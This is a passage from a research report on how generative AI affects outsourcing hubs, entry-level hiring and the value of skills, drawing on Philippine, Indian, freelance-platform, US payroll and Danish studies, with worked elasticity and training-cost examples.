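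Zapanta reports in *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift* that IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, blames not only AI but also slower investment decisions, geopolitical uncertainty and competition from South Africa, Egypt, Poland, Colombia, Costa Rica and Vietnam. Punongbayan also mentions a bipartisan bill to keep call centres in the US and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission to bring calls back onshore. Either could lead clients to postpone expansion before any rule takes effect.

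IBPAP has also lowered its forecast for the workforce at the end of 2026, from nearly 1.97 million to 1.96 million in July and 1.94 million in September, but kept its revenue forecast at about $42 billion. For 2027 it expects revenue to grow by 6.4 percent and the workforce by 2.6 percent, according to Shang Bao (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper in Manila. Madrid told reporters that the gap between the two growth rates was strong evidence that AI was already making the work more valuable.

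A forecast isn't evidence of what has already happened, and the results so far don't support Madrid. According to Nearshore Americas, Philippine outsourcing revenue grew by 9.2 percent and employment by 8.2 percent in 2023, compared with 5 and 4.4 percent in 2025. Revenue per worker rose by about 1 percent or less in each year, less than US inflation. If AI had already made Philippine workers much more productive, clients were not paying more for it.

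Headcounts may also miss some lost work. Philippine law lets an employer put workers on "floating status", which suspends them for up to six months without ending their employment. Nearshore Americas reports that Wipro put about 400 people in Cebu on floating status in late 2025, citing poor performance, and that the American firm TTEC allegedly did the same to at least 1,500. Former TTEC employees blamed the loss of a contract with the phone company Verizon. These cases don't prove that AI took the work, but a count of early job losses in the Philippines would have to include these workers. Madrid, however, said that AI trials had affected some entry-level jobs but that IBPAP's members had found other work for the people in them.

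### Fewer openings for beginners in India

The clearest evidence of harm comes from hiring. Ohnsorge used online job advertisements from South Asia to compare outsourcing occupations with others before and after ChatGPT's release. Outsourcing firms adopted AI quickly and then advertised fewer jobs, even as exports surged. The losses fell mainly on younger workers with a fairly good education, the group most outsourcing courses try to place, and on jobs where AI does people's work instead of helping them do it.

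According to Development Asia, a World Bank update from April 2026 similarly found that South Asian firms whose work was more exposed to generative AI before ChatGPT hired less after 2022.

Both results are hard to interpret because outsourcing and IT firms had probably hired unusually large numbers of people during the pandemic boom, so their job advertisements would have fallen more than other employers' even without AI.

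*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) compares firms within the Indian IT industry, which employs about 5.4 million people. It covers 13 listed companies from 2010 to 2025 and scores each one by how much of its business consists of work that language models could do. The workforces of the more exposed firms grew by 8.3 percent a year before 2022 and by 3.1 percent a year afterwards. Firms that sell engineering research and development, which is less exposed, kept growing at about 7.7 percent.

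The statistical results are weaker than those averages. Across all the data, firms one standard deviation more exposed than average cut their hiring by a further 0.4 percentage points a year, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In the years with the most reliable headcounts, the effect was 3.9 points and statistically significant. An earlier wave of cloud computing and machine learning, around 2016, had no such effect on hiring. But with only 13 firms, a few unusual ones can change the result. Engineering firms also have different customers from firms that maintain software for banks, and the engineering firms' customers may have kept spending.

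Even the more exposed firms were still growing after 2022. The slowdown reduced openings for new graduates without necessarily costing existing employees their jobs.

AI may have been reducing hiring in India well before ChatGPT. In *AI and Services-Led Growth*, Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues studied vacancies on the country's largest jobs website, where demand for AI skills in services had grown almost exponentially since 2016. They estimated the effect of an employer wanting more AI skills by using differences in how much new AI inventions affected each workplace. Workplaces that wanted more AI skills advertised fewer other jobs and offered lower pay for those jobs.

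The hardest-hit jobs were skilled ones, in management, the professions, analysis and communication. IBPAP expects growth in Philippine outsourcing to come from more complex work such as analytics, engineering and finance. Firms that move into this work may find that AI is reducing demand there too.

### Freelance contracts fell sooner

Online freelancing is a useful place to look for early effects of AI, because clients can stop buying as soon as they find a cheaper alternative. *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026) follows more than 2,700 skills on a large freelancing platform from January 2022 to December 2024. The platform's clients are mostly in the US, Australia and the UK, many of its freelancers are in South Asia, and about 91 percent of its contracts cross a border.

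The researchers scored each skill by asking a GPT model 100 times how well generative AI could do the work with minimal human input, then averaging the answers. On a scale of 0 to 10, software engineering scored 9.4 and proofreading 9.1, while firefighting scored 2.2 and sculpting 2.3. A few scores look odd, such as the 2.8 for the old programming language COBOL, which AI models can write. Errors like this probably make the measured effect smaller than the true one, because they count some skills that AI can do as skills it can't.

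Betai and Chen then checked whether work fell more after ChatGPT's release in skills with high exposure scores than in skills with low ones. For freelancers in developing countries, a skill with average exposure had 34 percent fewer contracts than it would have had if AI could do none of the work. The number of active workers fell by 35 percent. There was no measurable effect on freelancers in developed countries.

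Clients also spent less in total. Betai and Chen put the fall at 43 percent in their summary and 53 percent beside their regression results, but the lower figure is almost certainly right. Their regression measures spending in logarithms, and the change at average exposure is −0.53, a fall of about 41 percent. The 53 percent figure seems to come from reading the change in the logarithm directly as a percentage.

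Freelancers who stayed on the platform won 37 percent fewer jobs each, but each job was worth 41 percent more, so their total income did not change measurably. Betai and Chen conclude that clients now use AI for routine work and pay people for harder tasks. That fits the freelancers who stayed, but not the market as a whole. Total spending fell by an estimated 43 percent and contracts by 34 percent, which implies that the average contract was worth about 14 percent less. These estimates are imprecise, and the true average may not have changed, but there is no sign that better-paid work made up for the work that disappeared.

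The remaining work also went to fewer people, with the top 1 percent of freelancers increasing their share of jobs and earnings by 17 to 20 percentage points. Others tried to adapt, but mostly by moving to closely related skills, which were often even more exposed to AI. A graphic designer who learns photo editing, for example, has moved closer to what AI does well. The few who learned to work with AI gained the most.

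These results don't transfer directly to call centres. A freelancer's contract may last a few days, while an outsourcing firm usually signs for several years and handles customer records that clients are cautious about giving to a new system. The platform data also end in 2024, and AI models have improved a great deal since. The fall on the platform is therefore better read as an early warning for outsourcing centres than as an estimate of what has already happened to them.

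### How exports can rise while hiring falls

Whether AI creates or destroys outsourcing jobs depends on how much more work clients order when that work gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, E. If E is 1, clients buy just enough extra work to keep their total spending the same when the price falls. If E is below 1, they spend less, and if it is above 1, they spend more.

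Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each customer case by 60 percent, and competition forces the price down by the same amount. Each case now needs 0.4 times as much labour, and clients order 0.4^(−E) times as many cases. Employment changes by the product of the two:

jobs after / jobs before = 0.4 × 0.4^(−E) = 0.4^(1−E)

If E is 0.5, clients order 58 percent more cases, but a centre with 1,000 workers needs only about 630 of them. If E is 1, the centre still needs all 1,000. If E is 1.5, clients order almost four times as many cases, and the centre needs 1,580 workers. Slok is in effect assuming that E is above 1.

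In this simple version, revenue and jobs always move together, unlike in IBPAP's low scenario or the Indian data. They can move differently if the price falls less than the labour per case. That is likely, because wages are only part of the cost, AI also costs money, and outsourcing firms will try to keep some of the saving. The table compares the two versions for a centre that starts with 1,000 workers. In the second, labour per case still falls by 60 percent but the price falls by only 30 percent.

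| E | Jobs if price falls 60% | Revenue if price falls 60% | Jobs if price falls 30% | Revenue if price falls 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 630 | −37% | 480 | −16% |
| 1 | 1,000 | unchanged | 570 | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 1,580 | +58% | 680 | +20% |

In the bottom right of the table, the centre earns 20 percent more with about a third fewer workers. If the price fell by only 30 percent, E would have to be about 2.6 for employment to hold steady. A hub can therefore increase its exports and lose jobs in the same year, so export revenue is a poor guide to how many trainees can find work there.

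Madrid imagined 70 people doing work that used to take 100. He assumed the work would be worth at least as much as before, so the price wouldn't fall. If clients pay the same for the same work, they have no reason to order more, and 30 jobs disappear unless the firm wins new clients.

The actual changes so far have been much smaller than 60 percent. In the best-known experiment, customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more issues an hour, which means about 13 percent less labour per case. If E is 0.5 and prices fall as much as labour per case, employment would drop by 7 percent. Growth of 4 or 5 percent a year for other reasons would offset that drop within two years.

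Growth figures can also hide a large change in openings for newcomers. Suppose 5 in every 100 outsourcing workers leave the industry each year. If the industry grows by 4 percent a year, it needs 9 new people for every 100 it employs. If it shrinks by 0.7 percent a year, as in IBPAP's low scenario, it needs only about 4. The total workforce hardly changes, but the openings for people without experience, which training programmes depend on, fall by about half. This may be why headcounts in Manila look healthy while studies find weak hiring in India.

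### Will clients keep buying abroad?

The formula assumes that the extra work goes to the same places as before, but AI also changes how much clients save by sending work abroad. Suppose a case costs $10 to handle in the US and $3 in Manila, in line with the industry's claim that clients save 70 percent. Offshoring it saves $7. If AI cuts both costs by 60 percent, to $4 and $1.20, the saving is still 70 percent but falls to $2.80. A client that spends $3 a case on managing a distant supplier, checking quality and protecting data would then do better to keep the work at home. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* also raises the possibility that companies could reverse decades of offshoring, depending on how generative AI develops.

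AI can also make offshoring easier. Rogelberg reports that exports rose by 17.5 percent when eBay began translating its listings automatically, and the economist Emma Harrington thinks something similar may now be happening with labour. Agents who can write flawless English with AI's help can serve customers who would not have accepted their English before. But this helps Egypt and Vietnam at least as much as it helps the Philippines, since good English was one of the Philippines' main advantages over them.

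E also probably falls as work gets cheaper. A small business that could never afford a support line may buy one when the price halves, and companies may stop making customers wait in queues. But cheaper calls don't cause customers to lose more luggage or forget more passwords. Once a company answers every customer quickly, further price cuts bring little extra work, so each improvement in AI reduces jobs.

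AI that handles a case from start to finish would have an even larger effect, because extra demand creates no jobs if people do none of the work. Employment would then depend on the cases AI cannot finish and on customers who insist on speaking to a person.

### Retraining the people already in the industry

The Philippine industry is responding by teaching its workers to use AI and do more complex work. IBPAP says reaching the top of its new range depends on this and on expanding into services such as healthcare and finance. The main scheme is Project UNLAD (Uplifting National Labor through AI and Digital Skilling), a 740 million peso partnership with the government's technical training agency and technology department, according to Newsbytes.PH. Malaya (2025) reported that the project would contribute to a goal of training 340,000 people over three years, including applicants who narrowly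 failed to get a job.

IBPAP's best case for 2028 adds only 250,000 jobs, so much of this training must be for people who already work in the industry. That gives it an advantage over most courses in this report, because the trainees' employers know which tasks are changing. By the end of 2025, 24 companies had submitted 106 training programmes of their own under a related government scheme, according to the Daily Tribune (2026).

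If the 740 million pesos had to cover all 340,000 people, it would come to only about 2,200 pesos ($35) each. By the payoff formula, a course at that price repays its cost if average earnings rise by about $10 a year, even if the gain then shrinks by 25 percent a year. But $35 buys an introduction to AI tools, not the knowledge of medical billing or financial analysis that the better jobs need. Companies would also have trained some of these workers themselves, since most of IBPAP's members already called training their top priority in 2022.

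The other schemes are smaller still. IBPAP and the government's economic zone authority run an AI academy in Cebu, and the industry had given schools 1,641 computers by the end of 2025. None of the published results show whether trained workers kept their jobs or moved to better ones more often than colleagues without training. IBPAP will take three years to reach 340,000 people, so it could find out at little expense by randomly choosing which sites go first.

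### Countries that have not yet built a hub

AI may prevent countries that have no outsourcing industry from ever building one. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a joint study by researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank, calls this the "white-collar bypass". In today's rich countries, clerical work gave large numbers of people a route to better jobs and helped women enter the workforce. Office jobs make up a large share of the good jobs in poorer countries, and they are the most exposed to AI. Poorer countries could lose this route before many people have used it, much as Dani Rodrik found with factory jobs.

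Gmyrek and colleagues studied 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's workers. They measured exposure to generative AI with an index that scores nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations, based on a survey of 1,640 workers, expert reviews and AI models. About 32 percent of jobs in high-income countries are exposed, compared with about 15 percent in low-income countries. Most of the difference comes from jobs that AI could automate. The share of jobs in which AI could mainly help people do their work varies much less across countries.

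Poor internet access makes this worse for developing countries. People in jobs that AI could automate, such as clerks, usually have a good enough connection for their employers to replace them with AI, but many of those whom AI could help, such as teachers, lack the connection to use it. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that poorer countries may feel the disruption sooner than the benefits.

They also argue that standard measures overstate AI's effect in poorer countries, because people there do less analytical work than people with the same job title in rich countries. Using skills surveys from 46 countries, they found this difference even in occupations with high exposure scores. But this argument probably doesn't apply to outsourcing hubs. A call-centre agent in Nairobi who serves American customers does almost exactly what an American agent does, although a clerk in a Kenyan government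 office may do quite different work from an American clerk.

The consultancies Genesis Analytics and Caribou Digital estimate that AI could automate more than 40 percent of current tasks in Africa's outsourcing industry. *Skilling Revolution* (2025), by the South African youth employment organisation Harambee, describes their study. The share is 44 percent in finance and accounting, just over 40 percent in customer service and about 35 percent in data services for AI companies, work that some African firms have taken up as an alternative to call centres. Harambee at one point calls the 44 percent a share of "roles", but the study counted tasks, and a job can survive losing nearly half its tasks if clients order enough extra work.

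Junior workers face most of the risk. AI could take over more than half of the repetitive tasks in junior jobs such as data entry and customer service, but only 4 percent of the tasks in senior ones. This especially hurts a new outsourcing hub, which has few senior staff and usually wins its first contracts with simple work. Kenyan firms already struggled to gain the experience and scale that clients wanted, and new firms will find it even harder if AI does the simple work.

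Some training providers have changed their courses in response. ALX, which trains young people in Rwanda, starts everyone with three months of communication, critical thinking and time management before any technical training, and has added AI to all its courses. Its managers admit that some of the content quickly goes out of date because AI is developing so fast. Collective X, a South African programme, asks employers for written hiring commitments before it trains anyone, as the Dutch Make IT Work programme did. In 2026, Collective X planned to test shorter bootcamps and a scheme that lets employers try out young people before making an offer.

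Harambee's evidence on what employers want is limited because it comes from interviews and group discussions with staff and young people from two training programmes. Harambee observed that young people already in work could give few examples of using AI on the job, while those still in training used it much more. This is worth checking on a larger scale. If it was typical in late 2025, most of AI's effect on African outsourcing had yet to arrive.

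## What payroll data show about entry-level jobs

Most job-training programmes prepare people for a first job in a new occupation, so their results depend on how many beginners employers hire. American payroll records give the most detailed picture of this. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University used anonymised records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for more than 26 million US employees. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in the data each month.

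### What the payrolls show

The researchers ranked occupations by AI exposure and divided them into five groups. They found no sign of job losses across the economy. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. So for every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, and there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. The study's headline figure of 19 percent is the gap between 89 and 110, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. The same gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Meanwhile, the number of workers aged 35 to 49 in exposed jobs grew by about 10 percent.

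Firms reduced the number of young workers in AI-exposed jobs by hiring fewer, not by dismissing more. Since 2022, young workers have left these jobs less often than before, and departures fell at least as much as in other jobs. Young people already in these jobs were fairly safe, but there were fewer openings for young job seekers, the group that training programmes mostly serve.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at whether people in each occupation hand whole tasks to AI or work through them with it, using data that Anthropic publishes on conversations with its Claude models. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand over tasks. An occupation one standard deviation higher in how much users hand over had about 10 percentage points less growth in young workers. There was no such decline where people mostly use AI as an assistant. Pay hardly changed in either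 case, and young people's starting salaries showed no clear link to AI exposure.

Coding bootcamps and call-centre courses train people for two of the jobs with large falls in young workers' employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated monthly, shows that the number of young software developers and customer service representatives has dropped noticeably, while older age groups in both jobs have grown. Among home health aides, whose work is barely exposed to AI, the youngest group has grown fastest. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that in July 2026 young people's employment in jobs highly exposed to AI was 3 percent lower than a year earlier, the 34th month in a row with a fall.

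Women are more affected because more of them work in exposed jobs. About 44 percent of the women in the sample work in the most exposed group of occupations, compared with 32 percent of the men. Within that group, the number of young women has been falling by 4.5 percent a year and the number of young men by 2.5 percent. Many of the training programmes described earlier were for women, including the coding courses in Argentina and Colombia.

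### How reliable is the 19 percent figure?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. The estimate is most sensitive to education. Exposed jobs tend to need degrees, and when they control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the relative fall in the most exposed group halves, from 18 to 9 percentage points. When they also control for interest rates and remote work, the fall shrinks to 8 points and could be due to chance.

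If AI is best at the kind of knowledge people acquire at university, controlling for education hides part of AI's effect, so the larger estimate is better. But young graduates may be struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted studies during the pandemic, in which case the smaller estimate is better. Education can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same gap appears in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees.

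Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. Young employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones up to mid-2020, then fell about 30. By November 2022, the first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic boom, so a return to normal can't account for the 17 points lost since.

National surveys show a much smaller decline. In the American Community Survey, young employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 2 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The two sources show similar declines in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing. The Census Bureau also changed its survey weights in 2024, which explains part of the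 difference. The payroll figure is therefore probably too high for the whole economy but reasonable for the office sectors that most technical courses prepare people for.

Government records support the direction of the payroll findings. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses data that link employers to their employees. It finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Tucker also found some evidence that the trends began to shift around the start of the pandemic.

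### Interest rates and earlier slumps

The best-known critics, Iscenko and Curto Millet, blame interest rates. In *Looking for the Ladder*, they point out that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began its steepest rate rises in forty years and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, when OpenAI had not yet released the version of ChatGPT for companies and very few firms could have reorganised their work around AI. Both work for Google, which sells AI, but anyone can check these dates.

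They also explain why a general hiring freeze would look like a problem specific to young workers. Imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 that neither hires nor dismisses anyone for a year. The 22-year-olds turn 23 and nobody replaces them, so the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter. Every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues move up into it.

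*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), a reply by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, concedes part of this. When they control for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the fall among exposed young workers becomes significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain some of the earlier decline. But they found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than other occupations, such as those in construction. This measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and doesn't distinguish by age, so it may miss some of the effect of interest rates on young office workers. Using a different method, Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline by mid-2025 to monetary policy.

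Interest rates also don't easily explain the later years, since the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. The ageing effect explains why a freeze hits the youngest group, but not why the freeze was deeper in exposed occupations. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026).

A comparison with past recessions gives the sceptics more support. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared young and older workers in exposed and other industries. By the end of 2025, exposed industries had lost about 16 percent of their young workers relative to the other groups. The same calculation gives losses of 15 to 18 percent after the 2001 and 2008 recessions, before generative AI existed. But exposed industries also lost older workers then, whereas this time their number seems to have held steady or grown. Meng and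 Chen conclude that the data can't show whether AI caused the decline.

*AI and Young-adult Jobs*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, shows that the share of 22- to 25-year-olds in work has fallen at least as much among those without degrees as among graduates. Customer service and data entry, the jobs exposed to AI that people without degrees most often do, employed only about 3 percent of young workers. AI could still have an indirect effect if graduates who can't find office work take jobs that others would have had, but it's hard to explain the whole slump among young people this way.

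The cause of the shortage of entry-level openings matters to a government planning a course because it affects how long the shortage will last. If high interest rates caused it, students who enrol during the slump might graduate as hiring recovers, but if AI caused it, openings may keep shrinking while they study.

### What happened at firms that adopted AI

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. The survey shows which employers use AI, so the study does not have to infer this from job titles. Early-career employment has fallen in several of these occupations in Denmark too. But workplaces that encourage staff to use chatbots did not reduce their share of young workers any more than other workplaces did. Even if they had cut young staff by the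 largest amount the statistical uncertainty allows, AI would explain less than a quarter of the national decline. The earnings and hours of chatbot users changed by less than 2 percent compared with those of non-users.

This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI, but it has limits. The records stop in December 2024, before AI could reliably finish small programming jobs on its own. Firms that adopt AI may also differ from those that don't, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note, and may be growing for other reasons. And an employer that hasn't adopted AI can stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, a possibility Humlum and Vestergaard mention themselves.

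Other studies of individual firms conflict. Meng and Chen cite Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that American firms adopting AI slowed junior hiring, and Baird and co-authors, who found that firms adopting GitHub Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. In Norway, 35 percent of workers used generative AI in 2025, the highest share in Europe. Researchers there used three methods and found only a slight tendency for early-career workers to do worse, too small to be statistically significant, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026).

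The main estimates are easier to compare side by side. They use different methods, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Source | Period | What happened to young workers in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, payrolls | To June 2026 | 19% fewer than if they had kept pace with others |
| The same payrolls, most exposed group, controlling for education | To June 2026 | 9 points less growth than in the least exposed group |
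| American Community Survey | 2022–24 | 2 points less growth (payrolls: 13) |
| Tucker, government records | Ten quarters after ChatGPT | Down 12% |
| Meng and Chen, government records | To end of 2025 | 16% relative fall |
| Meng and Chen, household survey | To September 2026 | 12% relative fall, or 2% by another method |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | To December 2024 | No difference between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that didn't |

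Together, these studies make it likely that American office employers are hiring noticeably fewer beginners for jobs exposed to AI. It is much less certain how much of this is due to AI, but the evidence for an AI effect is stronger from 2024 onward than for earlier years.

### AI helped beginners most

If AI is reducing the hiring of beginners, that is surprising, because experiments have often found that beginners gain the most from it. In the best-known example, the customer-support experiment mentioned earlier, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to recommend what to write. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. *What is really happening to jobs*, by economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that the assistant helped agents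 resolve 15 percent more issues an hour on average, and new and less-skilled agents about 30 percent more. The best agents didn't get faster, and the quality of their answers fell slightly.

The assistant seems to have worked by spreading the best agents' habits. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI, notes that less-skilled agents began to write more like the best ones. Fewer agents left, and customers were happier. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

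A manager might therefore prefer beginners to experienced workers, who cost more. But the study, like the coding-assistant trials described earlier, covered only people who already had jobs, while the payroll data measure how many people get one.

### Why firms may still hire fewer beginners

The simplest explanation, as with outsourcing, is that each piece of work needs fewer people and customers may not bring enough extra work to make up for it. Lower turnover also reduces hiring, because call centres hire many people just to replace those who leave. An AI assistant that makes the job easier can therefore help current staff while reducing openings for new staff.

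A second explanation is that AI has made textbook knowledge easy to get, and that is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the same explanation for the falling return to schooling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on written-down knowledge, and that experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on practice. The second finding holds up when they control for education, but the first is no longer significant, so it may partly reflect the fact that exposed jobs employ many graduates.

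The third explanation concerns who pays for training. Beginners often cost more than their work is worth, and firms accept this partly because beginners also do routine work. Suppose a firm pays a beginner $50,000 in the first year and spends $15,000 of a senior colleague's time on teaching, while the beginner does routine work worth $45,000. The firm loses $20,000. Over the next two years, the employee's work is worth $15,000 a year more than the salary, so the firm ends up $10,000 ahead. If AI can do half of the routine work for almost nothing, the beginner's first-year work is worth $22,500, the first-year loss grows to $42,500, and the firm ends up $12,500 behind.

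The numbers in this example are invented, but the bargain is one that Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo analyse in their theory of apprenticeships, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. Beginners in effect do simple work in exchange for training. This can still work if AI makes experienced workers valuable enough. In the example, the firm would break even if the later gain rose from $15,000 to $21,250 a year. The bargain would also still work if beginners used the time AI saves them to do harder work, or accepted lower pay. So far, starting salaries show little sign of adjusting.

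Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, adds that the damage can occur even if entry-level employment doesn't fall. In Ide's model, beginners pick up practical skills by working beside experts, and the most capable experts each teach several beginners. Automating entry-level work raises output at first, but it can move beginners away from the best experts, so good practice spreads more slowly and the economy grows less. Technology that lets more beginners learn from the best experts raises growth instead.

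Nobody has yet tested these three explanations against each other. All of them fit a pattern of steady employment for older workers and fewer openings for young ones, but they suggest different policies. If firms need fewer people, more training can't create the missing jobs. If firms can no longer afford to teach beginners, a government could do more by paying part of a beginner's wage than by paying for more classes, and the supply of experienced workers in the 2030s would depend on that support.

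### What follows for training programmes

Almost everyone who was 22 to 25 in June 2026 was 18 to 22 when ChatGPT came out, so employers hired most of them afterwards. A 19 percent gap in their number therefore implies that firms took on roughly a fifth fewer beginners than they otherwise would have. In the earlier worked example, a $1,400 course with a 6 percent placement effect and slow erosion had a surplus of $400 per entrant. By a rough calculation, that surplus shrinks to about $60 if the placement effect falls by 19 percent, to 4.9 percent. It shrinks to about $240 with the 9-point estimate and about $360 with the survey's 2 points.

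This assumes that trainees keep their share of the remaining openings. They may not, because people with six-month certificates would be competing with university graduates who can't find better jobs.

We can learn little about older career changers from the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age as a stand-in for experience, so a 35-year-old shop assistant who retrains as a programmer counts in an age group whose employment has grown. But an employer would see that person as a beginner. A government that aimed its courses at people over 30 because of these figures could be making a mistake. Records of time spent in an occupation would be better evidence on career changers than records of age.

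### How far the American findings apply elsewhere

In poorer countries, low wages may protect beginners for a time. If software that does a beginner's routine work costs $6,000 a year, a firm saves $44,000 by replacing an American who earns $50,000, but nothing by replacing a clerk who earns $5,000. This protection won't last indefinitely, because AI prices keep falling. It is also weaker in outsourcing, where the foreign client can use AI at home instead. Job advertisements in South Asia already show a pattern similar to the one in American payrolls.

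The finding that beginners gain most from AI may not carry over to other kinds of work either. When researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant, the less-skilled ones had lower revenues and profits than similar people without it, according to SIEPR. They tended to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business, while the better performers picked out suggestions that did. Small-business owners have to judge the advice themselves, unlike support agents, who get help with a narrow job whose good answers are already known.

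Few poorer countries have published figures like the American ones, although some could. Researchers already use Peru's payroll records to evaluate training courses, and the same records could show how many people under 26 start formal jobs in each occupation every month. The records leave out informal work, but most technical courses prepare people for formal jobs. A ministry with these figures could see hiring fall before it paid for another year of training.

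## Which skills keep their value as AI improves

The payroll records suggest that it matters whether AI takes over a task or helps with it. A skill's value therefore depends on what AI leaves for people to do and on how many people can do it.

### Why the rest of a job can gain value

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automated 90 percent of a job, everyone would do the other 10 percent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents. The lawyer can spend more time on a client's strategy, and a better, cheaper service may attract more clients. But if clients bought no more legal work than before, firms would need fewer lawyers.

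Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect of automation on a job depends on which tasks machines take over. They compare two American jobs that computers changed greatly. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping tasks and kept the problem-solving, which takes specialised knowledge. Stock and inventory clerks lost the harder parts of their job, such as flagging goods priced below a government support price, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing.

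| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Typical hourly pay, 1980 | Typical hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 percent while nearly a third of their jobs disappeared. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 percent while their number almost tripled. Autor and Thompson argue that pay diverged because fewer people could do the accounting work left after automation, while almost anyone could do the remaining inventory work. Online shopping also created work for inventory clerks, but higher demand alone would have raised their pay.

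Autor and Thompson compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations to see which tasks had disappeared. They rated each task's difficulty by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. Relative to other occupations, those that lost simple tasks gained pay and lost workers, and the reverse was true of those that lost hard tasks. The data end before generative AI. Autor and Thompson also accept that accounting jobs may have disappeared because cheaper bookkeeping had already met all the demand for it.

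Both outcomes cause problems for a training programme. When a machine removes a job's simple tasks, the yearly gain from getting the job (g in the payoff formula) rises, but trainees must reach a higher standard to be hired, so the placement effect (p) may fall. When it removes the hard tasks, more people can get the job, but it pays less and employers may not require a course.

### The last task

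In some jobs, poor work on one task spoils the rest. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models such jobs by multiplying the quality of the tasks together. The title refers to the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose a manager spends four hours a day on scheduling and four on negotiating. If the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the two, then output is 4 × 4 = 16. Software then takes over the scheduling at the same quality. The manager can now negotiate for all eight hours, and output doubles to 4 × 8 = 32. The real gain would usually be smaller, because a second four hours of negotiating rarely helps as much as the first, but automating one task can still make a person more valuable at another.

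Output would fall from 32 back to 16 if the manager were replaced by software that negotiates at a quality of 4, the manager's old level. The firm would dismiss the manager only if the salary exceeded the 16 lost. Once the software reaches a quality of 8, the manager adds nothing and the gain ends. Pay can therefore rise through several improvements in AI and fall after the next.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models a similar path for a whole economy, in which total wages rise at first as machines take over more tasks, then peak and decline even though output keeps growing.

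A skill may also lose its value before AI is better at it than people. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps, several of which AI can carry out in a row. Stopping the chain for a person to do one step in the middle takes time, so a firm may leave that step to AI even though a person would do it better.

AI can affect two people in the same job very differently. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models workers who are good at different tasks within an occupation. In the model, when AI automates some of those tasks, workers who are good at the remaining ones gain, and those who were good at the automated ones lose. A programme that trains people for a growing occupation can therefore still teach them tasks that AI takes over.

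A skill keeps its value only if using AI's output requires it, AI can't supply it more cheaply, and few enough people have it that employers pay extra for it.

### Routine coding, data entry and scripted support

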